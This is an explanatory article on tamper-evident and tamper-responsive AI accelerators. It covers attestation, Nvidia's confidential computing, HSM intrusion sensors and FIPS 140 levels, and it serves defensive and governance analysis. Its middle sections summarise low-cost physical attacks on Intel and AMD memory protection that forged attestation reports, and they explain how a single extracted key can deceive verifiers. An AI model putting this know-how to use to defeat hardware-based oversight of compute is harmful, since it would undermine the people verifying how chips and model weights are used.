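# Tamper-evident and tamper-proof AI accelerators: the state of the technology and how to forecast its commercial arrival

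## What tamper-evident, tamper-responsive and tamper-proof mean for an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip for training or running AI models, together with its memory and circuit board. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Recent Nvidia accelerators can prove cryptographically which firmware (the low-level code that operates a device) they are running. Nvidia does not promise that this proof remains reliable if an attacker has the hardware and can open it. Estimates of how close the industry is to accelerators that an owner cannot secretly alter, and of when they will arrive, depend on which part of the machine needs protection, against whom, and what counts as arrival.

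### From the die to the rack

The die, a flat piece of silicon a few centimetres across, is at the centre of an accelerator and carries its computing circuits. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it in the same package hold the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the intermediate results of each calculation. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of this memory. The manufacturer mounts the package on a board, boards go into trays, and trays fill a rack.

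Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, linked by nine switches, that works as one system. Each tray holds two boards, and each board carries two GPUs, a general-purpose processor (CPU) and two network cards, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a design study for the research agency ARIA.

A secure enclosure is a physical barrier that resists, reveals or responds to tampering, and it could enclose any of these layers. A chip-level barrier can be added early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need something like a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale, to alter the logic behind it. Data that leaves the barrier needs encryption, because an attacker can tap any wire outside it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's traffic over PCIe, the standard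 connection to the rest of the server, would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. The figure is about 3% for NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, and about 11% for traffic between the die and memory. A barrier around both the die and the memory would therefore avoid the largest of these overheads.

Enclosures around a tray or rack are quicker to design because their dimensions follow common standards and they do not have to fit one particular accelerator. But an attacker who breaches one enclosure can reach many GPUs, and repairing a failed part requires opening a seal that is meant to stay closed.

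Other designs have no shell. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through the accelerator, so that no single alteration removes the control. Based on the figures in Ansari (2026), *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 10,000 of these blocks would occupy less than 1% of an H100's silicon.

Tamper-evident, tamper-responsive and tamper-proof hardware all differ from a "secure enclave", which is a boundary that hardware and cryptography maintain inside a running machine. Nvidia's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Encryption and keys form the boundary of that domain, and the rack has no sealed enclosure around it.

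### Four terms for physical protection

A tamper-resistant object is hard, but not necessarily impossible, to open or alter. A bicycle lock, for example, withstands bare hands but not an angle grinder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines tamper resistance as protection that raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all.

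A tamper-evident object shows afterwards that someone has interfered with it. The plastic ring under a bottle cap, for example, doesn't prevent anyone from opening the bottle, but it breaks the first time someone does.

A tamper-responsive device detects an intrusion as it happens and acts on it, like a cash box that sprays dye on the banknotes if a robber forces the lid open. For chips, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes responses ranging from zeroization, the automatic erasure of stored secrets, to permanent self-destruction.

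Tamper-proof means able to withstand every attacker, which is an ideal. Real safes, for example, are rated by how many minutes they hold out against tools. O'Gara and colleagues relax the definition to "every relevant attacker", so the same box may be tamper-proof against a smuggler but only tamper-resistant against an intelligence service. Petrie and Aarne judge that nation-states can probably compromise even the best existing enclosures.

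In practice, people use these terms more loosely. RAND's short guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a digital-asset custodian's statement that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls its proposed device for guarding model weights tamper-proof in the heading and tamper-resistant in the text. A buyer can learn little from the adjective alone and needs the threat model, the maker's statement of which attackers and attacks the product is meant to withstand.

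Products on sale already combine several of these protections. Entrust's *Physical Security* is a manual chapter that describes them for a family of hardware security modules, which are small protected computers that store and use cryptographic keys. Epoxy resin over the circuits resists intrusion, and a seal on the case breaks when someone opens it. One model also has sensors for abnormal temperature and voltage, and erases its unprotected secrets when a sensor trips. Entrust does not count the epoxy in the desktop unit as tamper-evident, because it is inside the sealed case where an inspector can't see it. Since tamper evidence is useful only if someone checks for it, Entrust tells customers to inspect seals for cuts and tears, lids for a flush fit, and vents for signs that someone has pushed an object through.

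### How a chip proves what it is running

Attestation is a signed report from a device, stating its identity and the firmware and settings it runs. It works in four steps:

1. The manufacturer fixes a private key in the chip, different for every chip, along with start-up code that nobody can change later. This is the root of trust, on which all later checks depend. The matching public key goes to whoever will need to check the chip's reports.
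2. When the power comes on, the start-up code checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and runs only firmware that passes. Engineers call this secure boot. A further safeguard, rollback protection, blocks a return to older firmware with known flaws.
3. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with the private key.
4. A remote verifier, such as a customer or an auditor, checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions.

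A trusted execution environment (TEE) adds hardware isolation, which keeps code and data inaccessible to the machine's own operator, even if the operating system is compromised. It typically encrypts data on the way to memory and decrypts it only for computation. Confidential computing means running work inside TEEs with attestation, so that a customer can check the environment before sending it any secrets.

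Attestation depends on the private key staying where the manufacturer put it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who read the key could load it onto a different chip, which could then answer in place of the original, and the verifier would still see a valid signature. The start-up check is also open to physical attack. Briefly disturbing the supply voltage at the right instant can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware. Attestation is therefore good evidence about the software, but it is evidence about the hardware only to the extent that something else keeps attackers away from the silicon.

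### Matching the protection to the attacker

The protection an AI accelerator needs depends on how badly an attacker wants to get in and how much they mind being caught. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes three settings on this basis.

| Setting | The attacker | Protection that fits |
|---|---|---|
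| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and is very averse to discovery | Attestation on ordinary tamper-resistant hardware |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends heavily but still wants to avoid discovery | Tamper evidence, with inspections |
| Openly adversarial | Spends very heavily and is indifferent to discovery | Tamper response that erases keys or disables the device |

Petrie and Aarne make the same pairing for the covert and open cases. The minimal case is less settled. They think today's TEEs may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them. But they also class companies under such regulation as covert adversaries, citing Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in cheating on emissions tests.

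Tamper evidence is enough where inspectors can visit, because a large violation requires altering many chips. Suppose an owner alters a fraction *f* of its chips, and an inspector examines *n* of them at random and recognises every altered one. The chance of finding nothing is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1% of the chips altered and 300 examined, that chance is about 5%. The seals can be breakable, as long as it is hard to break and restore thousands of them without detection. Inspectors must also count the chips, since an owner could report the altered ones as lost.

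Inspections help much less when the attacker wants a secret. Opening one accelerator may be enough to copy a model's weights, and the same 300 inspections would have only a 0.3% chance of finding that one chip among 100,000. Even if they found it, the weights would already have been stolen. The device therefore has to erase its keys before the attacker reaches them.

Tamper response is also necessary where inspection is impossible or would not deter tampering. Officials cannot inspect a chip that a smuggler has taken abroad, and a government that has openly broken an agreement has no reason to fear being caught. Erasing secrets may not be enough in these cases, because a chip without them might still compute. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a guarantee about future use needs a response that permanently disables the accelerator.

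Sources disagree about how much tamper protection to aim for. Ansari argues for tamper evidence rather than absolute tamper-proofing, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. CNAS treats tamper evidence as a feasible next step and full tamper-proofing as a later goal that would make inspections less necessary. Ansari's standard is more realistic for checking that parties keep an agreement they still want to be in, but it does little about a party that leaves the agreement and keeps the chips.

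### Who wants such hardware

Developers of advanced models want to protect their weights from theft. Gekker and colleagues say that training such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies the weights gets the result without doing the research. Their proposed "secure weight module" would store the weights and do all the computation on them inside one tamper-resistant boundary. The experts they consulted ranked it eighth in importance among AI security priorities, but it did not make the list of the ten most cost-effective.

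The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer would need to defend against attackers comparable to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. This includes tamper protection for an accelerator's computing cores and for the memory that holds unencrypted data. The draft also reports that the threat models of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks, and it advises developers to approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed, because new security hardware takes years.

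Cloud customers also worry about tampering, because they send private data or their own models to machines in somebody else's building. Confidential computing protects them against the operator's software and administrators, and physical protection would also guard against a technician with tools.

Export-control agencies want to know where chips go after they are sold, and some proposals would also disable chips that are diverted. CNAS (2024), announcing a later working paper, described existing controls on AI chips as difficult to enforce and open to evasion through shell companies. The earlier CNAS report proposes, among other remedies, an operating licence that the chip must renew periodically to keep running, but someone who defeats the hardware that checks the licence could run the chip without renewing it.

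Parties to an agreement on AI would need to verify how the other side uses its chips. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts that any such agreement would include rules on the use of AI chips and a way to check compliance, and studies devices that intercept network traffic as one method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that mechanisms on the chip would give the clearest view of its activity, because every other method has to infer that activity from outside. It also calls the hardware-security problems severe and unsolved, and warns that a flaw discovered late could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

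These groups differ in their relation to the hardware's owner. A developer guarding its own weights is the owner and has a commercial reason to pay for protection. For an export-control agency or a treaty partner, the owner is the suspected attacker, who gains little from the protection and may prefer a chip without it. Demand from these agencies and treaty partners probably won't lead to orders without a rule or access to a market that would otherwise be closed.

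### From prototype to wide use

Claims that protected accelerators are "coming" or "available" can refer to very different stages of development. A prototype shows that an idea works. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for accelerators that can guarantee compliance with rules on their use, aimed for "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. Its backers could have met that goal without putting a chip on sale.

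A sample is an early unit that a manufacturer supplies to selected customers to test while the design or specifications may still change. The software counterpart is early access. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's confidential computing as being in early access.

A product is on sale, or commercially available, when a buyer can order it and receive it. The equivalent for software security features is general release. Nvidia, for example, described its protected mode as "generally available" on servers with eight Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. A high rating on a readiness scale does not necessarily mean that a product is on sale. Ansari's top rating, "currently deployable", covers functional prototypes as well as systems in production.

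Wide use comes later still, because new accelerators join a large stock of old ones. Petrie and Aarne use data from the research institute Epoch AI to estimate that the previous generation remains useful for the most advanced AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers technical work at leading firms, not this replacement period. The first delivery is the date that matters to a developer guarding its own weights, but parties to an agreement would have to wait for wide use or find another way to account for the unprotected chips still running.

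## Nvidia's confidential computing: what attestation proves, and what physical access undoes

Nvidia's confidential computing is the most developed protection for AI accelerators available today. It relies on encryption and attestation and has no seals or tamper sensors, so it cannot show whether someone has opened the case. In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers undermined the CPU's part of such systems with equipment costing about $50 to $1,000.

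A TEE separates three roles that would otherwise require trusting one company. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes them as running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. A cloud company such as Microsoft might run the chip, a processor maker such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. Nvidia's system extends this separation from the CPU to the GPU, where most AI computation happens.

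### One session, from the factory to the decryption key

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a bank, which wants to run it on its own server. The developer doesn't want the bank's administrators to copy the weights, so it sends the weights encrypted and releases the key only after a check. The steps below combine a description by Nvidia with the company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

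1. During manufacturing, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into the GPU. Software, firmware and the rest of the server never have access to it.
2. The bank switches the GPU to confidential mode and restarts it. The GPU runs only firmware with Nvidia's signature, disables its debugging port, and blocks the server's remote-management controller from every path to customer data. It also turns off its performance counters, because their readings could give clues about the work in progress.
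3. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the bank's own operating system. The CPU must have a TEE for this: Intel's is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.
4. The Nvidia driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware inside the GPU agree on a secret session key. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method for deriving a shared secret over a line that others can read.
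5. The GPU signs a report on its hardware and firmware, and the CPU supplies measurements of the virtual machine. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service compares the combined evidence with a reference integrity manifest, a list of known-good values.
6. If everything matches, a key broker sends the decryption key for the weights into the virtual machine. The broker is a separate server that holds the key until then.
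7. The model runs. When the session ends, the system clears the GPU's state and destroys the temporary keys.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory directly. On most current systems, the driver therefore puts encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU copies it from there and decrypts it internally. Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, can also encrypt data on the PCIe link, which avoids the extra copying, but only if the CPU, firmware and driver support it.

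Messages between the CPU and GPU carry a tag that reveals any alteration. Both ends also count the messages and use the count in the encryption. If someone records a valid message and sends it again, decryption fails because the receiver's count has increased.

A successful check shows that a GPU with a genuine Nvidia key had approved firmware and settings when it signed the report. A GPU in developer mode, which leaves the performance counters open, fails the check. The check normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. But the evidence ages during the session, and Nvidia's release notes (2025) recommend repeating the check regularly.

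The check does not cover mistakes in the bank's application, which could leak data from inside a genuine TEE. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* excludes such mistakes from the protection, along with attacks on availability. The bank can always refuse to run the model, for example, or cut the power.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking Nvidia's design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security study, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect. Its researchers reconstructed the architecture, tested whether data stayed protected on different routes between CPU and GPU, and reported their findings to Nvidia. A customer who accepts an attestation report therefore relies on Nvidia's engineering as well as the mathematics of the signature.

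### Letting the developer set the conditions

The key broker can require more than proof that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia product. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that lets a developer specify where its weights may be decrypted and later withdraw access if the conditions change.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a protected workload gets the key to a model's weights. The workload asks the broker for a challenge, a number that the broker will accept only once. The attestation evidence ties this number to a measurement of the running software and to a key for receiving secrets. The broker checks the signatures, the chain of certificates behind them, whether any certificate has been revoked, and whether the evidence is recent. It then encrypts the key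 to the weights so that only this workload can open it.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at two cloud providers. The public version's quick-start demonstration, however, runs both sides in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. They can find errors in the protocol's logic, but developers who want to know whether a particular server will protect their weights have to test it.

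### From one GPU to a rack

Nvidia added confidential computing in stages, each covering a larger part of the machine. Eight-GPU servers matter because the largest models do not fit in one GPU's memory.

| System | Hardware announced | Confidential mode in general release | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Hopper GPU | March 2022 | February 2024 | None, since each virtual machine has one GPU |
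| Eight Hopper GPUs | March 2022 | 2025 | Unencrypted |
| One Blackwell GPU | March 2024 | August 2025 | None, since each virtual machine has one GPU |
| Eight Blackwell GPUs | March 2024 | 2026 | Encrypted |
| 72 Vera Rubin GPUs | January 2026 | Not on the support list for version 1.1.0 of Nvidia's confidential-containers design | Encrypted |

Early access for single Hopper GPUs began in July 2023, and Nertney and Mandakolathur date general release to February 2024. So when Petrie and Aarne described the feature as in early access in April 2025, that was out of date for single GPUs.

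Protected PCIe, the mode for eight Hopper GPUs, encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted, which Nvidia says improves performance. Attestation in this mode covers the GPUs and the four switches that connect them. It can therefore prove what firmware the switches run, but anyone who manages to tap the NVLink wires can read the data on them.

Blackwell closes this gap with dedicated circuits that encrypt and decrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply on Nvidia's developer forum to the question *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Nvidia's white paper of August 2025 described up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, but the software still supported only one, according to release notes from the same month. A forum user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 servers worked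 with a newer driver. The cloud company Corvex completed a production deployment on 3 March 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*.

Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its confidential-containers design, a tested combination of hardware and software for running AI in TEEs, then listed multi-GPU B200 servers as generally available. Version 1.1.0 added the newer B300, according to a later edition of the *Release Notes*. Both versions require Intel or AMD CPUs. The GB200 NVL72 rack, which uses Nvidia's own Grace CPU, is on neither list, so the confidential mode covers eight-GPU Blackwell servers but not the 72-GPU Blackwell racks.

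Confidential computing on the Vera Rubin NVL72 is supposed to cover a whole rack. Nvidia announced the system at the CES trade show in January 2026, and VentureBeat, describing the announced design, called it the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. In earlier generations, the confidential mode for a single Blackwell GPU reached general release about 17 months after the hardware was announced. For a single Hopper GPU and for eight Blackwell GPUs, it took about two years.

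### How much speed it costs

Nvidia reported in 2026 that AI models using confidential computing run at up to 98% of their unprotected speed. The company tested a version of Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on an HGX B300 server with Intel's TDX. It compared the same setup with protection on and off, using 4 to 256 simultaneous requests.

Output per GPU fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. The average loss was 4.9% for requests with 1,024 input tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) and 2.8% for requests with 8,192. Every answer was 1,024 tokens long. Across all 14 combinations, speed averaged about 96% of the unprotected speed, which is a better planning figure than Nvidia's "up to 98%".

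These results cover inference, not training. Nvidia lists time to first token among its measurements but gives no figures for it in the results table. The test used two open-source software packages with changes that reduce the overhead, so an older installation may be slower.

Nvidia attributes the overhead partly to the extra time it takes to send each piece of work to the GPU securely, which matters most when the pieces are small. The rest comes from encryption, which slows data transfer between the CPU and GPU. Programs that keep their data inside the GPU will therefore slow down only a little, while programs that constantly move data back and forth could slow down much more than the benchmark suggests.

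Even so, the slowdown is probably too small to be the main reason a customer would refuse protection when serving a model. Other barriers are larger. In a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC, cited by VentureBeat, 84% of respondents reported difficulty validating attestation and 75% reported a shortage of skills.

### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD supplies one of the CPU TEEs that Nvidia's system depends on. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia builds confidential computing into every component of its own rack, while AMD's competing Helios rack, presented in October 2025, gives priority to open standards for connecting accelerators. AMD's tamper sensors are on the Versal TR, a different kind of chip from its accelerators.

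Cloud companies can offer confidential AI without protecting the accelerators they design themselves. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google announced confidential cloud servers with H100 GPUs in May 2025. Those servers use Nvidia's GPUs and protection rather than Google's TPUs. The blog also says Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all promoting confidential computing for AI in 2024, but that is weaker evidence that Amazon's Trainium accelerators or Google's TPUs are protected than a specification for those chips would be.

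Google designs TPUs and operates most of them in its own data centres, and Amazon does the same with Trainium. An attestation report from such a chip can protect a customer against a dishonest technician or a compromised operating system, but the customer must still trust the cloud operator, because the same company secures the chip and runs it. A chip from an independent maker separates those two roles, which better firmware on the operator's own chip would not do.

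### What the makers exclude

Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" in Nvidia's threat model and exclude "sophisticated" ones, but they do not draw an exact line between the two. One of their stated goals is to stop interposers, devices inserted into a connection to observe or change its signals, from leaking data from PCIe or DDR memory.

DDR is the ordinary server memory attached to the CPU, so Nvidia depends on Intel and AMD to keep this promise. Both companies exclude physical attacks on that memory from their threat models. The whole system therefore has less physical protection than a reader of Nvidia's white paper might expect.

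Academic teams demonstrated the consequences four times in about a year:

- Battering RAM gave its researchers access to memory that Intel's and AMD's TEEs should have protected, for about $50, and neither Intel nor AMD, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, treated it as a flaw within its threat model.
- WireTap defeated the confidentiality of SGX, Intel's older TEE for individual programs, for under $1,000, and Intel declined to issue an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities.
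- TEE.fail exposed attestation keys on servers with newer DDR5 memory for about $1,000, and both Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) kept such attacks out of scope.
- DDRop, from September 2026, used the lack of a freshness check in Intel's and AMD's memory protection, for under $200, and both companies again replied that it was outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

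These attacks require physical access to the server, and DDRop also requires control of its software. The operator of a data centre has both, and is the party that confidential computing is supposed to keep out.

A vendor may still fix a flaw that its threat model excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different problem that also requires physical access. AMD fixed that problem as an extra precaution. The weaknesses in memory protection are harder to fix because they lie in the hardware. SC Media reports that no simple software patch is feasible for DDRop.

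### Why encrypted memory can return old data

Memory protection can keep an attacker from reading a value (confidentiality), detect that someone has changed it (integrity), and detect that it is out of date (freshness). For example, when the owner of a prepaid account spends its $100 balance, the balance in memory becomes zero. Without freshness protection, an attacker who could restore the old encrypted balance together with its old integrity check could get the processor to accept the $100 again, because both would be genuine.

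According to Intel's (2026) table of protections, its server CPUs provide confidentiality, integrity and freshness against software attacks. Against physical attacks, they provide partial confidentiality and no freshness. They provide no integrity against these attacks in the standard mode, but partial integrity in a stronger mode called Cryptographic Integrity.

Confidentiality is only partial because the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result under a given key. Someone who observes the memory for a long time can therefore recognise repeated values, though a single look reveals little. Varying the encryption with every write would hide the repetition, but the processor would have to store an extra changing number for every block.

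The stronger mode adds a check value of just under 30 bits to each 64-byte block. Intel stores it in space that normally holds error-correcting codes, so it uses no extra memory or bandwidth. This weakens error correction, which makes the memory less reliable. Intel recommends the mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it doesn't provide freshness.

Checking freshness adds more overhead because the processor has to track the latest version of every block. One terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion 64-byte blocks, and their version numbers would not fit on the CPU. The version numbers have to be stored in the same memory, where an attacker could restore old ones along with the old data. The classic solution is an integrity tree, in which each group of version numbers has a check value, groups of check values have check values of their own, and so on up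 to a single root that stays on the chip.

The overhead grows with the amount of memory protected. If every point in the tree covers eight below it, *N* blocks need log₈ *N* levels, rounded up. A protected area of 256 megabytes has about 4 million blocks and needs 8 levels, while a terabyte needs 12. In the worst case, reading one block requires another read at almost every level. With 8 bytes for each entry, the tree would also take up about a seventh as much space as the data it protects. Real designs reduce these extra reads by keeping recently used parts of the tree on the chip, but programs that use memory heavily can still take more than twice as long to run.

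Intel's original SGX provided replay protection, but only for small areas of memory. According to *SecScale* (2024), designers found it difficult to protect more than 256 megabytes without the hardware overhead outweighing the benefits. Intel and other makers then moved to designs that protect much more memory but lack replay protection. *SecScale* proposes to restore replay protection by letting the processor use data before verification is complete, and by replacing the single tree of counters with a forest of smaller structures.

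Nvidia can protect the links between CPU and GPU against replay with little overhead. Messages on a link arrive in order, so one counter at each end is enough to detect an old message. A processor can read memory in any order, so a single counter isn't enough to tell whether a particular block is current. The CPU at the other end of the link has no equivalent protection for its memory.

A fix would need new hardware in a future CPU generation, and the CPU maker would have to accept slower or smaller protected memory to stop an attack that its threat model currently excludes. Demand from cloud customers might justify that tradeoff, but Intel's and AMD's replies give no sign that either company plans to make it.

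### Memory inside the package

CPU memory usually comes in modules that plug into sockets on the motherboard so that technicians can replace them, which also makes the connections easy to reach. A data-centre GPU's main memory is inside the same package as the computing die, so reaching its connections would mean opening the package without breaking the chip.

Nvidia treats the package as part of the protected area and leaves the data in its high-bandwidth memory unencrypted, so the GPU can use it at full speed. But on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips are outside the package, Nvidia says the GPU encrypts everything it exchanges with them.

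The published attacks on CPU memory therefore do not carry over directly to an H100 or B200. The package makes an attack harder, but it has no sensors to detect one, and an attacker who reached the memory connections would find unencrypted data. In the previous section's terms, the package is tamper-resistant rather than tamper-responsive. It protects well against a technician with a few minutes, but less well against a laboratory that has several spare GPUs to destroy while practising.

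### Two reports about one machine

A GPU's report covers its firmware and settings, but not the program that sends the GPU work or receives the results. The CPU's report covers the virtual machine but can't establish on its own that the attached GPU is genuine. If a verifier checked the two reports separately, both could be valid and still come from different machines. The verifier might then release a model's key to a protected virtual machine that uses an unprotected GPU.

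The reports therefore have to refer to the same session. A verifier can require both to include its single-use challenge, which rules out old reports, and can tie them to the keys that the CPU and GPU use to communicate. OPAQUE's standard does this by binding the challenge, the software measurement and the key for receiving secrets to one launch.

Because the reports are bound together, the GPU's attestation also depends on the CPU's. SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that confidential virtual machines are the trust anchor for Nvidia's GPU confidential computing. By breaking the CPU's protection, the researchers could also break GPU attestation without extracting the private key that Nvidia fuses into the GPU.

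Even if Nvidia added better physical protection to its GPUs, the combined system would still be vulnerable to an attacker who can forge the CPU's half of the evidence. A tamper-responsive accelerator would therefore need either an equally well-protected CPU or attestation that doesn't rely on the CPU.

### What one extracted key can do

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) points out that current TEEs rely on the assumptions that nobody with physical access can extract the root of trust cheaply and that nobody can forge an attestation. Because the makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, neither assumption is justified when the attacker has the machine.

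The TEE.fail researchers produced a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The verifier worked correctly, because the report's signature was mathematically valid. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE's standard cannot detect an extracted key either.

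Stealing a key that is unique to one chip directly compromises only that chip's identity. But many verifiers accept any genuine chip of an approved type, so one stolen key is enough to deceive them. An attacker could use it to sign attestations for a computer that has no protection. If each of *N* chips has an independent probability *p* of having had its key stolen, the chance that at least one key has been stolen is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For 100,000 chips, each with a probability of one in 100,000, that chance is about 63%.

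The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key by putting its certificate on a public list, and verifiers then reject reports that depend on it. This works only if the manufacturer finds out about the theft. A verifier might notice one chip identity in two places at once, but not if the thief uses the key sparingly. Until the key is revoked, every report the thief signs looks valid, and revocation cannot recover weights that a developer has already released.

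Revocation also harms the chip's owner. The key that the maker fused into a GPU is permanent, so the GPU could no longer attest under that identity. On a CPU, the maker may be able to issue new attestation keys, but the fault in the server's memory protection would remain, leaving it open to the attack that exposed the old ones.

Verifiers can reduce the risk by accepting only particular machines in places they trust. Intel advises anyone relying on its attestation to find out how well the machines are physically protected, and says owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. Users usually depend on cloud companies to guard the hardware, as Bellemare describes. The physical protection then comes from a locked building and the company's reputation, and the attestation report adds protection against software attacks.

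That arrangement can be reasonable for a developer who rents GPUs from a large cloud provider. It is much weaker in the earlier bank example, because the bank holds the server and is also the party the developer wants to keep away from the weights. It is weaker still for an export-control agency or a treaty partner. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and other services that collect reports from installed GPUs have the same limit when the owner is the suspect.

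Attestation also depends on signature schemes, the mathematical methods for creating and checking signatures. The maker chooses a scheme when it designs the chip, and a firmware update may not be able to replace one built into the fused key and start-up code.

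## Hardware security modules: small computers that already erase themselves when opened

Nvidia's accelerators have no sensors to detect someone opening them, but some other computers do have such sensors. Many hardware security modules (HSMs) erase their keys when they detect an intrusion, and companies have sold such devices since the 1990s. Banks use HSMs to protect customers' PINs, and certificate authorities use them to protect the keys they use to sign websites' certificates. HSMs are much smaller than AI accelerators and produce much less heat, so only part of their design carries over to accelerators.

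### How an HSM detects an intrusion and erases its keys

*Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, a 2000 survey by Weingart, describes the design IBM uses. A plastic sheet printed with fine conductive lines surrounds the whole circuit board. A drill or probe that goes through the sheet breaks a line or connects two of them, which changes their electrical resistance. IBM embeds the wrapped board in hard resin that is chemically similar to the lines, so it is difficult to remove one without damaging the other. A metal case encloses the resin.

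A monitoring circuit checks this mesh continuously. In the ENFORCER R1, an HSM from the New York company Private Machines, the circuit sends a random signal through the mesh and compares it with what comes back, so an attacker can't replace a cut line with a steady voltage from outside.

The circuit has to keep working when the device is unplugged, for example during shipping, so it runs on a battery. The battery also powers the memory that stores the keys, which loses its data without power. To erase the keys, the device cuts power to this memory and connects its supply pin to ground. Letting the battery die also destroys the keys rather than exposing them.

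Additional sensors detect conditions that could prevent erasure. Below freezing, this kind of memory can retain its contents for seconds to hours without power, and X-rays can permanently imprint them. Abnormal voltages can make the erasing circuit fail. The device therefore treats cold, radiation and unusual voltages as attacks. Designers have to allow for shipping when they set the limits, since a cold cargo hold could otherwise wipe a new unit.

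The erasure must also be fast. According to Private Machines' *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2021), the ENFORCER erases a single key that encrypts all the others. This takes less than a microsecond when its security processor is off and 300 microseconds when it is on. Weingart warns that explosive cutting charges can penetrate a package at nearly 25,000 feet per second. At that speed, the jet from a charge would travel more than two metres in 300 microseconds, so it could destroy the erasing circuit before it erased the key.

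### What a FIPS 140 level means

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, and federal agencies need validated modules to protect sensitive data. An accredited laboratory tests each module. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate. The standard has four levels of physical security:

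| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial components, or none for a module that is only software |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection and erasure for penetration from any direction, with protection against abnormal temperature and voltage |

Most buyers don't need Level 4. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* gives Level 3 as the usual requirement for certificate authorities' private keys, and Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* presents Level 3 as a selling point. For accelerators, this suggests that commercial demand alone can support good physical protection without supporting the best.

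A Level 4 certificate is evidence that a laboratory examined particular versions of the hardware and firmware and found that they met the standard. It isn't an estimate of how much money or time an attacker would need. The agencies don't test reliability or give a warranty, so a data-centre operator also can't learn from the certificate how often the device will erase itself by mistake.

Weingart argues that any judgement of physical security depends on when someone makes it, because attackers' tools improve and become cheaper. NIST's certificates therefore stay active for a limited period, normally five years, according to the US Election Assistance Commission's memo *Use of “Historical” FIPS modules* (2026).

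### IBM's coprocessors, from research to product

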